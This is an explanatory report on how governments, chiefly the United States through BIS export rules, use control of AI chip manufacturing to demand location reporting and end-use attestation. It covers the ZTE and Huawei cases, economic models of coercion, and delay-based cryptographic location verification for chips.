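# How governments use control of chip manufacturing to require location checks and end-use guarantees

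## How AI chips are made and which governments can set conditions

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run large AI models in data centres, such as Nvidia's H100 or the chips in Huawei's Ascend series. Very few factories can make the most powerful AI chips, and those factories depend on machines, software and designs from a handful of countries. A government that can stop one of these supplies has leverage, meaning it can make another party accept an obligation by threatening to withhold something that party cannot easily replace. The United States has used this leverage mostly to block sales. It cut off the Chinese telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei between 2018 and 2020, and since October 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced chips to China as a whole. A government can also allow a sale but attach conditions. These may require someone to check where the chip is, its maker and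 buyer to vouch for its use, or the chip itself to help with the checking.

Which conditions a government can set depends on which part of the supply chain it can reach, and the parts lie in different countries.

### From the design to the data centre

Nvidia, based in California, designs the H100 but owns no chip factory. Its engineers lay out the circuits with specialised software, most of which comes from two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and from Siemens EDA, an American business with a German owner. The cost of design keeps most companies out. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, designing a leading AI processor costs more than $500 million for the 5-nanometre manufacturing generation, and projections for 3 nanometres and below exceed $700 million. AMD is Nvidia's main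 American rival. Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres.

Nvidia sends the finished design to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, or manufacturer of chips designed by other companies. TSMC builds the circuits layer by layer on a silicon wafer, then cuts the wafer into individual pieces, called dies. The machines for this come from a few countries. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography systems that print the finest patterns. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan supply much of the equipment for depositing, etching and inspecting the layers. Pottinger's *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors* describes ASML as an integrator of more than 100,000 components, often from sole suppliers.

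According to CSIS, TSMC made over 90 per cent of the world's advanced chips as of 2023. People often confuse this figure with TSMC's share of all foundry work, which is lower. The wider foundry market includes older processes used to make chips for cars and household appliances, where TSMC competes with United Microelectronics in Taiwan, GlobalFoundries in the United States and SMIC in China. For AI chips, the relevant share is of leading-edge fabrication, the manufacture of logic chips with the most advanced processes in volume production. TSMC's only serious rivals there are Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States. The 90 per cent figure depends on the definition of "advanced", which has no fixed boundary. It also doesn't measure Taiwan's share, because TSMC's total includes chips made at its newer plants abroad, where other governments' laws apply.

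A die needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to become a usable AI chip. HBM consists of stacks of memory that sit beside the processor, which runs far below its capacity without them. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all HBM. TSMC joins the H100's die to its memory, but for other chips a separate packager, such as ASE of Taiwan or Amkor of the United States, may assemble and test the parts. US rules call an outside packager an OSAT, for "outsourced semiconductor assembly and test". Server makers then mount the packaged chips, typically eight to a machine. These companies include Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron of Taiwan and Dell and Supermicro of the United States, and they have assembly plants in several countries.

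Later in the supply chain there are many distributors and resellers, none as dominant as TSMC, and a server may change owners more than once before anyone switches it on in, say, a Malaysian data centre. A government can therefore most easily threaten the companies at the start of the chain, even though it wants to know where the chips end up and how they are used.

### How far a government's law reaches

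A government has the most control over what happens in its own territory. Taiwan can block exports of wafers, the Netherlands can block exports of lithography machines, and South Korea can block exports of memory. Countries that make none of these things also have power within their borders. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their processor imports and power use. No foreign government can order such checks in Malaysia without its help.

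A state can also set conditions based on a company's nationality. It can bind its own companies wherever they operate, and it can restrict a rival's companies by controlling what its exporters sell them. The United States does both. For example, an exporter needs a US licence to send an advanced chip to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Frankfurt, even though the subsidiary is subject to German law.

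The United States claims even wider authority, extending to goods and technology that have left the country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules, known as the Export Administration Regulations. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets their scope, covers everything inside the United States and everything of US origin, wherever it is. It also covers foreign goods with more than a set share of controlled US content. That share is 25 per cent by value for most destinations and 10 per cent for a few heavily sanctioned ones, though some goods have no minimum. Under the foreign direct product rule, it also covers certain foreign goods made with US technology, even if they contain no US content.

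Whether an item within this scope needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. BIS classifies items by code, with AI chips under 3A090 and the computers that contain them under 4A090. It reviews licence applications under a published policy. An applicant should expect a refusal under a "presumption of denial" but can negotiate under "case-by-case review". In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The change affects conditions as well as sales, because BIS can attach conditions only to licences it grants.

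These rules often refer to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The group includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, along with 18 others according to a TechCrunch count repeated by The Vanguard USA. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China; the rules name Macau separately. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) reports that before November 2026, exporters needed licences to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to anywhere in the world if the recipient or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.

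### Total processing performance

BIS needs a measure of which chips are powerful enough to matter, and its main one is total processing performance, or TPP. The definition stands in a technical note to entry 3A090:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The factor of 2 is there because the multiplication and the addition are counted separately. The bit length is the length in bits of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result is used.

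Nvidia rates the main server version of the H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That rating already counts multiplications and additions separately, so MacTOPS is half of it, 494.5, and the TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. At 8 bits the chip performs about twice as many operations on numbers half as long, and the result hardly changes, which is the purpose of the weighting: a designer cannot lower the score by quoting a different number format. (Nvidia also advertises rates twice as high for matrices in which the chip can skip half the entries because they are zero. The regulatory figure leaves that trick out.)

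TPP measures only arithmetic. Two chips with the same score can differ a good deal in how fast they fetch data from memory, and large AI models depend heavily on that speed. Some BIS rules also take memory speed into account. According to the law firm Pillsbury's summary, the January 2026 policy for China covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

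### The foreign direct product rule

Suppose a British company designs a chip about as powerful as the H100, TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and neither the design files nor the silicon enters the United States. Section 734.9(h) of the regulations, the advanced computing version of the foreign direct product rule, determines whether US law applies.

The chip must first be of a listed kind. With a TPP near 16,000 and a data-centre purpose it falls under 3A090, so it is. (HBM has its own line in the same entry, 3A090.c, which is how the rule can extend to memory stacks from South Korea.)

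The rule also requires a link to American technology, which can take either of two forms. The first is that the chip itself is the "direct product" of listed technology or software that is subject to US regulations. BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024), a summary table, defines a direct product as the immediate product of using the technology or software. In this case, the relevant software would be the American design software. The second is that the factory, or any "major component" of it, is the direct product of listed US-origin technology or software. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, wherever it was assembled. A single etching tool from an American supplier is normally enough, and every leading-edge foundry uses such tools. The British company's chip would therefore still meet this requirement if the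 company switched to non-American design software.

The last test is the destination. The seller must have "knowledge" of where the chip is going, which in these regulations includes awareness of a high probability. BIS's August 2024 table limited this test to particular country groups and to companies from Macau and D:5 countries wherever they operate. The current text covers "any location worldwide". That wording remained after November 2026, when BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 plan for licensing AI chips worldwide that it had never enforced. Morrison Foerster calls the retention of the worldwide scope alongside the rescission a major development.

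The British chip is therefore subject to US regulations wherever it goes, but whether it needs a licence depends on the buyer and the destination. If the buyer is a German company with German owners and customers, the destination alone does not make a licence necessary. TSMC must still satisfy BIS about who designed the chip, because BIS (2026) presumes that any advanced logic chip leaving a foundry or packager is a controlled data-centre chip until the company overcomes that presumption. If the buyer's parent is Chinese, the chip needs a licence in Germany, as it would in China. Since 19 November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, has required licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports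 the shipment. The rule also requires a licence for chips going to a data centre, in any country, that gives companies from Macau or D:5 countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 758 H100s at the score worked out above; TechCrunch estimated 750.

BIS has applied the same reasoning to other products. Under its rule for chipmaking equipment, a Dutch or Japanese machine bound for China can fall within US jurisdiction if it contains any chip from a plant with US-derived equipment, though BIS exempts some suppliers from the licence requirement. For a time, the regulations also treated a data centre full of controlled chips as a "plant" and the weights of an AI model trained there (the numbers that make up the model) as its product. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists that provision among those BIS removed in November 2026.

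Legal jurisdiction does not guarantee control. BIS officials may carry out checks abroad before a licence is granted and after goods are shipped, but the regulations commit them to respect the host country's law as far as possible, and a company that obeys US rules must still obey local ones. TSMC complies chiefly because it could not keep a leading-edge plant running for long without American machines, parts and servicing. The legal tests reflect this dependence and would mean little without it. Pottinger makes the same point about export controls in general, calling alternative sources of supply their Achilles' heel. The legal basis for US controls is also weaker for data centres. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that providing computing power as a service was not subject to its regulations.

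### Three obligations and who can carry them out

Governments now discuss three kinds of conditions. Location reporting means telling the exporter or the government where a chip is, by inspection, audit or signal. End-use attestation is a statement by a designer, factory, packager or buyer about what a chip is, or who will use it and for what. A verification function is a feature in the chip's circuits or built-in software that lets an outsider confirm such a statement without having to trust whoever made the statement.

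Governments rely on the buyer to report where chips are. The data centre's operator controls the building and can let an inspector in, but can also unplug a server and ship it elsewhere. A foundry can't report a chip's location because it sends its dies to a packager and may never learn where they end up. A designer can write software that lets the chip respond to a distant server, but the response has to travel over the operator's network. CSIS notes that advanced chips have no network connection of their own, that some data centres stay off the internet for security, and that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. A chip's failure to respond is therefore poor evidence that anyone has moved it. Even a correct location reveals little about how a chip is used. In CSIS's example, a chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor.

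Attestation can start earlier, at the foundry, which has the design files and the die and can therefore judge whether the product is a large AI processor. The foundry also knows which company placed the order, but it may not know who stands behind that company. CSIS reports the allegation that Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. If that is true, the foundry could describe each die accurately and still be wrong about the customer. Further down the supply chain, the data-centre operator has the information about users, because it signs the contracts with them. The November 2026 rule requires exporters to obtain information about the data centre's own checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. Holland & Knight point out that if the data centre cannot or will not supply enough of this information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew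 of the forbidden use. The chain can extend past the data centre's customer, because BIS also counts it as a forbidden use when a customer from an unrestricted country rents the chips and trains a model on behalf of a Chinese company.

A chip's designer controls its verification functions because it decides what circuits the chip contains, writes its firmware (the low-level software that runs on the device) and holds the cryptographic keys that make the firmware trustworthy. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that the H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, power consumption and traffic to other chips. Their makers meant them for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari rates reusing them as the cheapest way to meter a chip's work and the weakest against an owner who wants to cheat. Purpose-built meters would be harder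 to fool, but Ansari cites an estimate that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years before enough chips with these meters were in use. A government that wants verification sooner is therefore limited to what a software update can add to existing chips.

A foundry manufactures what the designer has drawn, so it cannot add any of these functions on its own, but it can refuse to manufacture a design that lacks them. A government with authority over the foundry could therefore impose a feature on a foreign designer over whom it has no direct authority, as long as the designer has no other foundry to use.

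## 2018 to 2022: cutting off ZTE and Huawei, and why concentration gives power

The United States first made supply conditional on monitoring in 2018, when it cut off ZTE and then let the company pay to regain access. It made no such deal over Huawei in 2020 or over the controls on China in October 2022, so the ZTE settlement is the closest precedent for the conditions that governments now want to attach to AI chips.

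### ZTE: a supply ban exchanged for monitoring

ZTE, based in Shenzhen, was China's second-largest maker of telecoms equipment and could not build its products without American parts. Compliance Week's *The ZTE Department of Commerce Monitor* lists the San Diego chip designer Qualcomm among the suppliers of critical parts. In March 2017 ZTE admitted to 380 violations of US export rules, most notably a multi-year scheme to build telecoms networks in Iran with American equipment. It agreed to pay BIS a civil penalty of $661 million, part of it suspended, and to submit six audit reports. It also accepted a seven-year ban on dealing in anything subject to US export rules. BIS suspended the ban for as long as ZTE kept to the terms.

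A year later ZTE told BIS that two of its letters had contained false statements about the discipline of 39 employees involved in the violations. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce (2018), the company had rewarded the illegal activity with bonuses. BIS put the ban into force on 15 April 2018, and Covington's *Department of Commerce Activates Denial Order Against Chinese Telecommunications Company ZTE* (2018) gives its end date as 13 March 2025. *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement* (2018), a law firm's client alert, notes that the ban covered even common off-the-shelf components and commercial software, so ZTE could not escape it by designing a few sensitive parts out of its products.

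In early May, less than four weeks after the ban began, ZTE announced that it had ceased its major operating activities. On 13 May President Trump said that he was working with President Xi to get the company back into business, because "Too many jobs in China lost." The law firm Thompson Hine (2018) reports that he acted against the advice of US law enforcement and intelligence officials.

The two sides signed a new settlement in June that raised the total civil penalty to $1.761 billion. ZTE had already paid $361 million of this. It had to pay another $1 billion within 60 days and keep $400 million in an American bank for ten years as a deposit against further violations. In July, once ZTE had paid, the Bureau of Industry and Security lifted the ban but kept every other condition.

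Those conditions let US officials see inside the company in ways that the law alone would not have allowed. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Superseding Settlement Agreement*, BIS selects a "special compliance coordinator", and ZTE pays for the coordinator and a staff that both sides expected to number at least six. The coordinator reports equally to ZTE's leadership and to BIS, but only BIS can remove the coordinator. ZTE must give the coordinator access to all personnel, records, computer systems and facilities that bear on export compliance, and must keep the relevant records in the United States or make them fully accessible from there. The settlement requires nine audits over the ten years, including three already required by ZTE's 2017 guilty plea. ZTE had to replace both companies' boards within 30 days and dismiss its senior leadership. In August BIS chose Roscoe Howard,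 a former federal prosecutor, as coordinator.

One clause of the settlement is close to the end-use checks that governments now discuss for AI chips. ZTE agreed to let US officials verify, inside China, how it used goods subject to US rules. The settlement exempted checks on ZTE's transactions after 2 March 2017 from the existing understanding between the two countries' commerce ministries. ZTE could still withhold documents as Chinese state secrets, but it had to describe each one and show that it had asked Beijing to release it. The coordinator monitors the company's conduct through its people and paperwork, and the settlement did not require any device to report its location.

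BIS can still bring back the ban, now for ten years, if ZTE breaks the terms before June 2028.

### Huawei: reaching a foundry in Taiwan

Huawei was harder to cut off because it designed many of its own chips and had them made outside the United States. In May 2019 BIS placed it on the Entity List, so suppliers needed a licence to sell it American goods. TSMC kept making Huawei's chips in Taiwan because they contained too little American content for US rules to apply.

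BIS closed that route on 15 May 2020 by extending the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei had designed and a foreign plant had made with American equipment. TSMC took no new orders from Huawei after that date, and it stopped shipping in mid-September, when a 120-day grace period for wafers already in production ended. In August BIS had widened the rule to chips designed by other companies, so that Huawei could not buy comparable ones instead.

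Huawei relied on its stockpiles for a time and sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, in November 2020. Its reported revenue fell by about 29 per cent in 2021. Part of that fall came from no longer counting Honor's sales, but Huawei had sold Honor largely because it could not get parts. Unlike ZTE, Huawei kept operating, and it later returned to the market with advanced chips made in China.

Huawei got no equivalent of the ZTE settlement. BIS licensed some sales to the company, including Qualcomm chips for 4G phones, but it never published a set of obligations that Huawei could accept to regain access to TSMC.

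### October 2022: controls on a whole country

On 7 October 2022 BIS moved from restricting individual companies to restricting advanced chips for all of China. The rule required a licence for any chip that scored at least 4,800 on the measure now called TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, scored 4,992 and reached exactly 600. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, essentially the same processor with its connection speed cut to 400, which it could sell until BIS dropped the connection test in its October 2023 revision.

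Pottinger, who argues for tighter controls, considers the restrictions on chipmaking more significant than those on buyers. BIS required licences for American products going to Chinese plants that made logic chips at 16 nanometres or below, and would refuse them by default. It also controlled components for chipmaking machines and limited what Americans could do for China's advanced chipmakers. At the same time, BIS extended the treatment it had devised for Huawei to 49 other Chinese companies.

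A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, had said that the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies but now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. That aim left little to bargain over, because inspecting Chinese data centres would not have widened the American lead. ZTE, by contrast, could satisfy BIS by obeying export law.

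### Surveillance and denial

BIS could halt a company in Shenzhen within a month because the company needed so many parts from American suppliers. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains this kind of power in general terms. New users tend to join whichever service already has the most users, and the busiest companies learn fastest and spread their costs most widely. As a result, most business ends up passing through a few hubs, and a user who wants to leave must persuade many others to leave too. Companies create these hubs for efficiency, but a state with authority over a hub can use it against an adversary.

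A state can use a hub against an adversary in two ways. The first is to gather information that passes through the hub. This is called the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's plan for a building in which one observer could watch everybody. The second is to shut the adversary out, which is called the chokepoint effect. Both require physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, and both depend on the state's own institutions. To gather information, officials need the power to obtain an operator's records, which strong privacy laws can prevent. To shut an adversary out, they need a legal means of making the operator turn customers away.

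Farrell and Newman test this on two networks. SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels, carries the messages banks use to arrange payments, and by 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions. When the United States and its European allies agreed, they could read these messages and exclude banks from the network. On the internet, American agencies could collect data from American companies even when allies objected, but they had no comparable law to make those companies cut off other countries.

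The position is nearly the reverse for advanced chips. BIS can stop a sale through its licensing system, but no hub records a chip's later movements as SWIFT records each payment. A government that wants to follow the chip has to make that information a condition of supply. BIS did this with ZTE, using denial to obtain surveillance. Farrell and Newman's two effects allow for this combination, but their main cases do not examine it.

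Their evidence comes from finance and the internet, and they mention supply chains only briefly. Extending their argument to chips still seems reasonable. They exclude markets such as oil, where many suppliers compete and no single point controls the trade, and leading-edge fabrication is far more like SWIFT than oil. The Huawei case also shows that a government can extend its jurisdiction by changing a regulation. BIS gained its hold over Huawei's orders this way in May 2020, when TSMC had the same plants and American machines as in April.

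### What a target will accept

Farrell and Newman identify who has power over a network but not how much the holder of that power can extract. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) addresses this with an economic model in which a dominant country, or hegemon, asks foreign companies for payments, trade restrictions or political concessions. The hegemon cannot legislate for those companies, so it can only offer them a choice between complying and losing access to the goods and services it controls.

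Let V be what the target earns with the hegemon's supplies, V° what it would earn without them, and c the cost of the obligation. The target accepts only if

c ≤ V − V°

Suppose a company would earn 100 with American parts and 20 without them. To keep the parts, it will accept obligations that cost it up to 80. If another supplier would let it earn 70 without American parts, the limit drops to 30, and it will refuse an inspection regime costing 40 that it would have accepted before. The United States can raise the limit by making American parts more valuable or the alternatives worse.

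ZTE's shutdown showed that it had almost no alternative. Another $1.4 billion in payments and deposits, a new board and ten years of outside supervision were still better for ZTE than closing. The ban's breadth added to the pressure. *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, attributes the hegemon's power to coordinating threats across separate economic relationships. A manufacturer that loses one component can look for a replacement, but ZTE lost its American chips and software at once.

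The inequality also explains why the two later cases produced no comparable monitoring. Once a government has withdrawn supply with no prospect of return, the target is already at V° and gains nothing by accepting an obligation. The government must offer to restore some of the supply before the target has a reason to accept one, as BIS did with ZTE in June 2018.

ZTE's earlier behaviour is harder to reconcile with the simple inequality. The company was already under the suspended ban when it sent BIS the second false letter, in July 2017, and the ban would have been just as ruinous then. It presumably doubted that BIS would find out or act. The inequality can allow for this doubt. If p is the chance that the hegemon both detects a breach and carries out its threat, the target complies only if c ≤ p(V − V°). With a possible loss of 80 and a one-in-four chance of punishment, the limit on c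 falls from 80 to 20. p may fall if a president reverses a ban after four weeks. An outside coordinator with access to the company's records raises p, so using a threat to secure monitoring can also make the threat more effective.

A company may want to cooperate, but its government can forbid it to. According to the settlement, ZTE handed over documents during the investigation only after Beijing had raised no objection. In a separate paper, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger compare threats against companies with threats against governments. A hegemon that threatens a government gives up some of the advantage of dealing with companies directly, but that government may be able to influence domestic companies over which the hegemon has little power. For location checks in China, Beijing's consent might matter more than any data-centre operator's.

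### Why power falls faster than market share

How much a target loses depends on how well it can replace the missing supplies. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) credits this idea to the economist Albert Hirschman but notes that he never calculated how much substitution would occur or what its consequences would be. Clayton and colleagues use a standard trade model to quantify it.

Imagine a buyer that combines similar inputs from several suppliers. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily it switches between them when their prices change. A high σ means that the inputs are close substitutes. With σ constant and greater than 1, the cost of one unit of the combined input is

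P = (Σ aᵢ pᵢ^(1−σ))^(1/(1−σ))

where pᵢ is supplier i's price and aᵢ is the weight of its product in the buyer's mix. Each supplier's term, as a fraction of the sum, equals its share of the buyer's spending. If suppliers with a combined share s withdraw, the sum shrinks to (1−s) of its former size, and unit cost rises by the factor

P′/P = (1−s)^(−1/(σ−1))

Clayton and colleagues derive the same expression for the price of a country's foreign inputs. If σ = 3, losing 90 per cent of supply multiplies unit cost by 3.16, while losing 60 per cent multiplies it by 1.58. So when the hegemon's share falls by a third, from 90 to 60 per cent, the cost increase it can impose falls by almost three-quarters, from 216 to 58 per cent. This is because the buyer's cost after a cutoff depends on the supplies the hegemon does not control, which grow fourfold, from 10 to 40 per cent.

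The table gives the same factor for other values. Clayton and colleagues use σ = 1.78 for financial services and σ = 6 for all other goods and services together.

| Share of supply withdrawn | σ = 1.78 | σ = 3 | σ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 366 | 10.00 | 2.51 |
| 90% | 19.1 | 3.16 | 1.58 |
| 80% | 7.9 | 2.24 | 1.38 |
| 60% | 3.2 | 1.58 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 1.6 | 1.20 | 1.07 |

None of these columns is an estimate for AI chips. In their main calculation, Clayton and colleagues group chips with all other non-financial goods and services, and they caution that such broad categories can hide a country's control of particular inputs. They find that finance is an important source of American power and that nearly all Chinese power comes from manufacturing. A low σ seems more plausible for leading-edge chips, at least at first, because engineers must rework a design made for TSMC before Samsung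 can manufacture it.

In the formula, s is the hegemon-controlled share of this buyer's purchases, so it would also be a mistake to use TSMC's 90 per cent share of world advanced-chip production. The formula also assumes that the remaining suppliers can meet extra demand at their old prices, which a foundry with full plants cannot do. Clayton and colleagues describe the medium run, after companies have rearranged their purchases, and the damage in the first months can be much worse.

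Home production softens the blow. Let f be the share of the buyer's spending that goes to foreign suppliers, and let ς be the elasticity between foreign and home products. The factor for all inputs together becomes

(1 − f + f(1−s)^((ς−1)/(σ−1)))^(−1/(ς−1))

Clayton and colleagues set ς at half of σ because they reason that home products are a poorer substitute for foreign ones than foreign ones are for each other. With σ = 3 and ς = 1.5, losing 90 per cent of foreign supply multiplies a buyer's costs by 2.37 if it already gets a fifth of its inputs at home, and by 1.64 if it gets half. If the hegemon can withdraw all foreign supply, the buyer's costs rise 25-fold and 4-fold respectively.

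Huawei in 2020 was close to this last case, but with hardly any home supply to fall back on. TSMC and Samsung were the only foundries that could make its best phone chips, and both used American tools. As s approaches 1 and home supply approaches zero, the cost in the formula grows without limit, meaning that the buyer cannot get the product at any price. Huawei did stop producing its most advanced phone chips. Its survival doesn't contradict the model, because it had stocks of chips and income from other businesses.

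### When several governments share control

Clayton and colleagues model a single hegemon and leave the case of several to future research. In their estimates, they compare the United States acting alone with an American-led coalition that includes the euro area, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and therefore every government with major control over advanced chip production. They assume that all coalition members withdraw supply together, while Farrell and Newman treat such agreement as something states have to negotiate.

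Disagreement between the governments greatly weakens a cutoff when they control competing suppliers. Suppose three allies hold 50, 25 and 15 per cent of a target's supply of some machine, and outsiders hold the other 10 per cent. With σ = 3, the allies together can multiply the target's costs by 3.16. If the ally with 15 per cent keeps selling, the factor drops to 2, which removes more than half of the cost increase. The largest ally acting alone can multiply the target's costs by only 1.41.

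Much of the chip supply chain works differently, because its steps are complements. A foundry needs both Dutch lithography machines and American etching tools, and an AI chip needs both memory and a processor. Any government that controls one of these inputs can therefore stop production by itself. Bargaining is harder, because the target wants a working supply of chips, and no single government can promise that if another may still refuse.

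Conditions that governments set separately also add up. Suppose, for illustration, that losing supply would cost a target 100 and that three governments each impose conditions costing 40. The target would accept any two sets of conditions but refuse three, because three would cost it 120. The governments would do better to agree on one set of checks and accept each other's results.

The three American cases fit this fairly well. Washington needed no help against ZTE because the parts were American. Its claim over American tools was enough to make TSMC comply with the restrictions on Huawei. The equipment controls of October 2022 depended more on other countries, because Dutch and Japanese companies also supplied China's chipmakers. Pottinger describes the American move as a down payment, made in the hope that allies would accept commercial sacrifices of their own. The Netherlands and Japan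 introduced equipment controls in 2023.

### Why targets build substitutes

A government that expects pressure has a reason to make refusal less harmful to itself. In the model of Clayton and colleagues, it may subsidise a home alternative or restrict its own companies' use of the hegemon's products, which they call anti-coercion policy. In the simplest version of the model, every country cuts its ties with the hegemon completely, and all would have been better off with neither the coercion nor the defence against it. Clayton and colleagues present this as a stark illustration, and their fuller model allows for partial separation.

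The result comes from economies of scale. A dominant supplier is hard to replace because its rivals never get enough business to improve. When a government moves orders to a home supplier for security, that supplier gains volume and improves, which makes it easier for the next buyer to switch. The steep cost curve strengthens this effect. Clayton and colleagues estimate that another provider with just 10 per cent of the market can be enough for a small or medium-sized economy to withstand much of the pressure. China, a much bigger buyer, would need far more capacity.

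In their model, the hegemon can gain by limiting its own demands. If it credibly commits to taking only part of what it could, other countries have less reason to leave, and it may end up with more in total. It can also keep its exports cheap so that foreign alternatives never reach a useful size. By this logic, buyers would be less likely to switch suppliers over a location check with a fixed purpose and a firm limit on data collection than over one they expected officials to widen every year. Farrell and Newman see the greatest danger in driving away allies, who are better placed than adversaries to build alternatives or already control important hubs.

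It is harder to establish whether the American cut-offs caused China to build substitutes. Farrell and Newman report that the ZTE ban appears to have prompted Beijing to reconsider its dependence on foreign chipmakers. But Pottinger traces the policy to 2014, when China's State Council set a goal of meeting 70 per cent of the country's chip demand with domestic production by 2025. He also cites an estimate that China had earmarked $160 billion in subsidies by 2017, a year before the ban. In December 2022, two months after the new controls, Reuters reported plans for roughly another $150 billion. That timing is consistent with the cut-offs having led China to build substitutes, though China might have spent much of this money anyway.

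Subsidies could pay for Chinese factories, but as long as TSMC accepted its orders, Huawei had little commercial reason to give its best designs to a less capable foundry at home. The 2020 rule cut Huawei off from TSMC, which gave China's foundries a large customer with no alternative.

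## 2023 to 2026: how a chip can prove where it is

After October 2022, Chinese buyers could no longer order Nvidia's best chips, but they could still look for them in other countries. Smugglers often send chips to China or Russia through shell companies in places the controls do not cover, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers that BIS had no reliable way to know where chips ended up after the first export. BIS could refuse licences for more countries, but that would also hurt honest buyers there. It could also ask for proof that exported chips were still where they should be.

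### Early proposals

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training, so that inspectors could later check how a developer had used the chips. He also suggested a central registry of chips and their owners. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, discussed location checks and operating licences that a chip would need to keep running. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, considered limiting how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips.

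Asher Brass and Onni Aarne asked for much less in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another American think tank. They wanted a software feature that would let owners prove roughly where their chips were. They distinguished two tasks that people often confuse: finding a chip that could be anywhere in the world, which is hard, and confirming that a chip is outside a restricted country, which is easier and often enough for export controls. CNAS (2025) later recommended that designers add such software so that an owner could prove a chip was not in China.

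Under its validated end-user scheme for data centres, BIS made one kind of approval for foreign sites depend on whether the applicant could show that chips had stayed in the intended country. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025), from rebuilding.tech, reports that BIS named delay-based verification as a possible method. BIS removed the scheme in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight.

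### A signed reply and a clock

Delay-based location verification relies on the fact that no message travels faster than light. If a server sends a chip a request and soon receives a response that only that chip could have produced, the chip must be nearby.

The chip therefore needs a secret key, a long number stored where ordinary software cannot read it. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm a signature made with the secret key. A certificate issued at manufacture ties the public key to that particular chip. This allows device attestation, in which the chip cryptographically proves its identity and state, such as which firmware it is running.

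A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number that it has never used before. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature and uses its own clock, not the chip's, to measure the time between sending and receiving. Nobody can prepare the reply in advance because the number is new, and no other machine can sign it without the key.

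Light covers about 200,000 km a second in optical fibre, or 200 km in a millisecond. The message has to go out and come back, so the chip's distance from the landmark is limited by

d ≤ 200 × T / 2 = 100 × T

where d is in kilometres and T is the round trip in milliseconds.

Suppose a company says it keeps an H100 in Malaysia, and a landmark in Kuala Lumpur receives the signed reply after 5 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 500 km from Kuala Lumpur. It cannot be in mainland China, because the nearest part is about 2,000 km away and a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds over fibre. Even if the message went by radio at the full speed of light, the limit would rise only to 750 km, which still rules out mainland China.

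In practice the chip will be much closer than the limit, because cables bend, routers hold messages in queues, and the chip needs time to sign. Each of these lengthens T and so enlarges the circle. If signing took 2 of the 5 milliseconds, the chip would be within 300 km, but subtracting those 2 milliseconds would be safe only if no chip could sign faster.

A slow reply leaves a much larger area where the chip could be. At 25 milliseconds the circle has a radius of 2,500 km and includes southern China as well as all of Malaysia. The chip may have moved, or it may be in Kuala Lumpur on a congested line. An owner who deliberately slows the reply therefore can't use it to show that the chip is where it should be. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* makes this point in favour of the method and adds that an unusually large possible area would itself be a reason to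 alert the authorities.

### Narrowing the area

The 5-millisecond reply rules out China but does not show that the chip is in Malaysia, which matters if the licence names a Malaysian data centre. The chip could still be in Singapore, only about 300 km from Kuala Lumpur. If a second landmark, in Penang, gets a reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 km of Penang and so cannot be in Singapore, about 600 km away. The Indonesian city of Medan is within range of both landmarks, so a third would be needed to rule it out.

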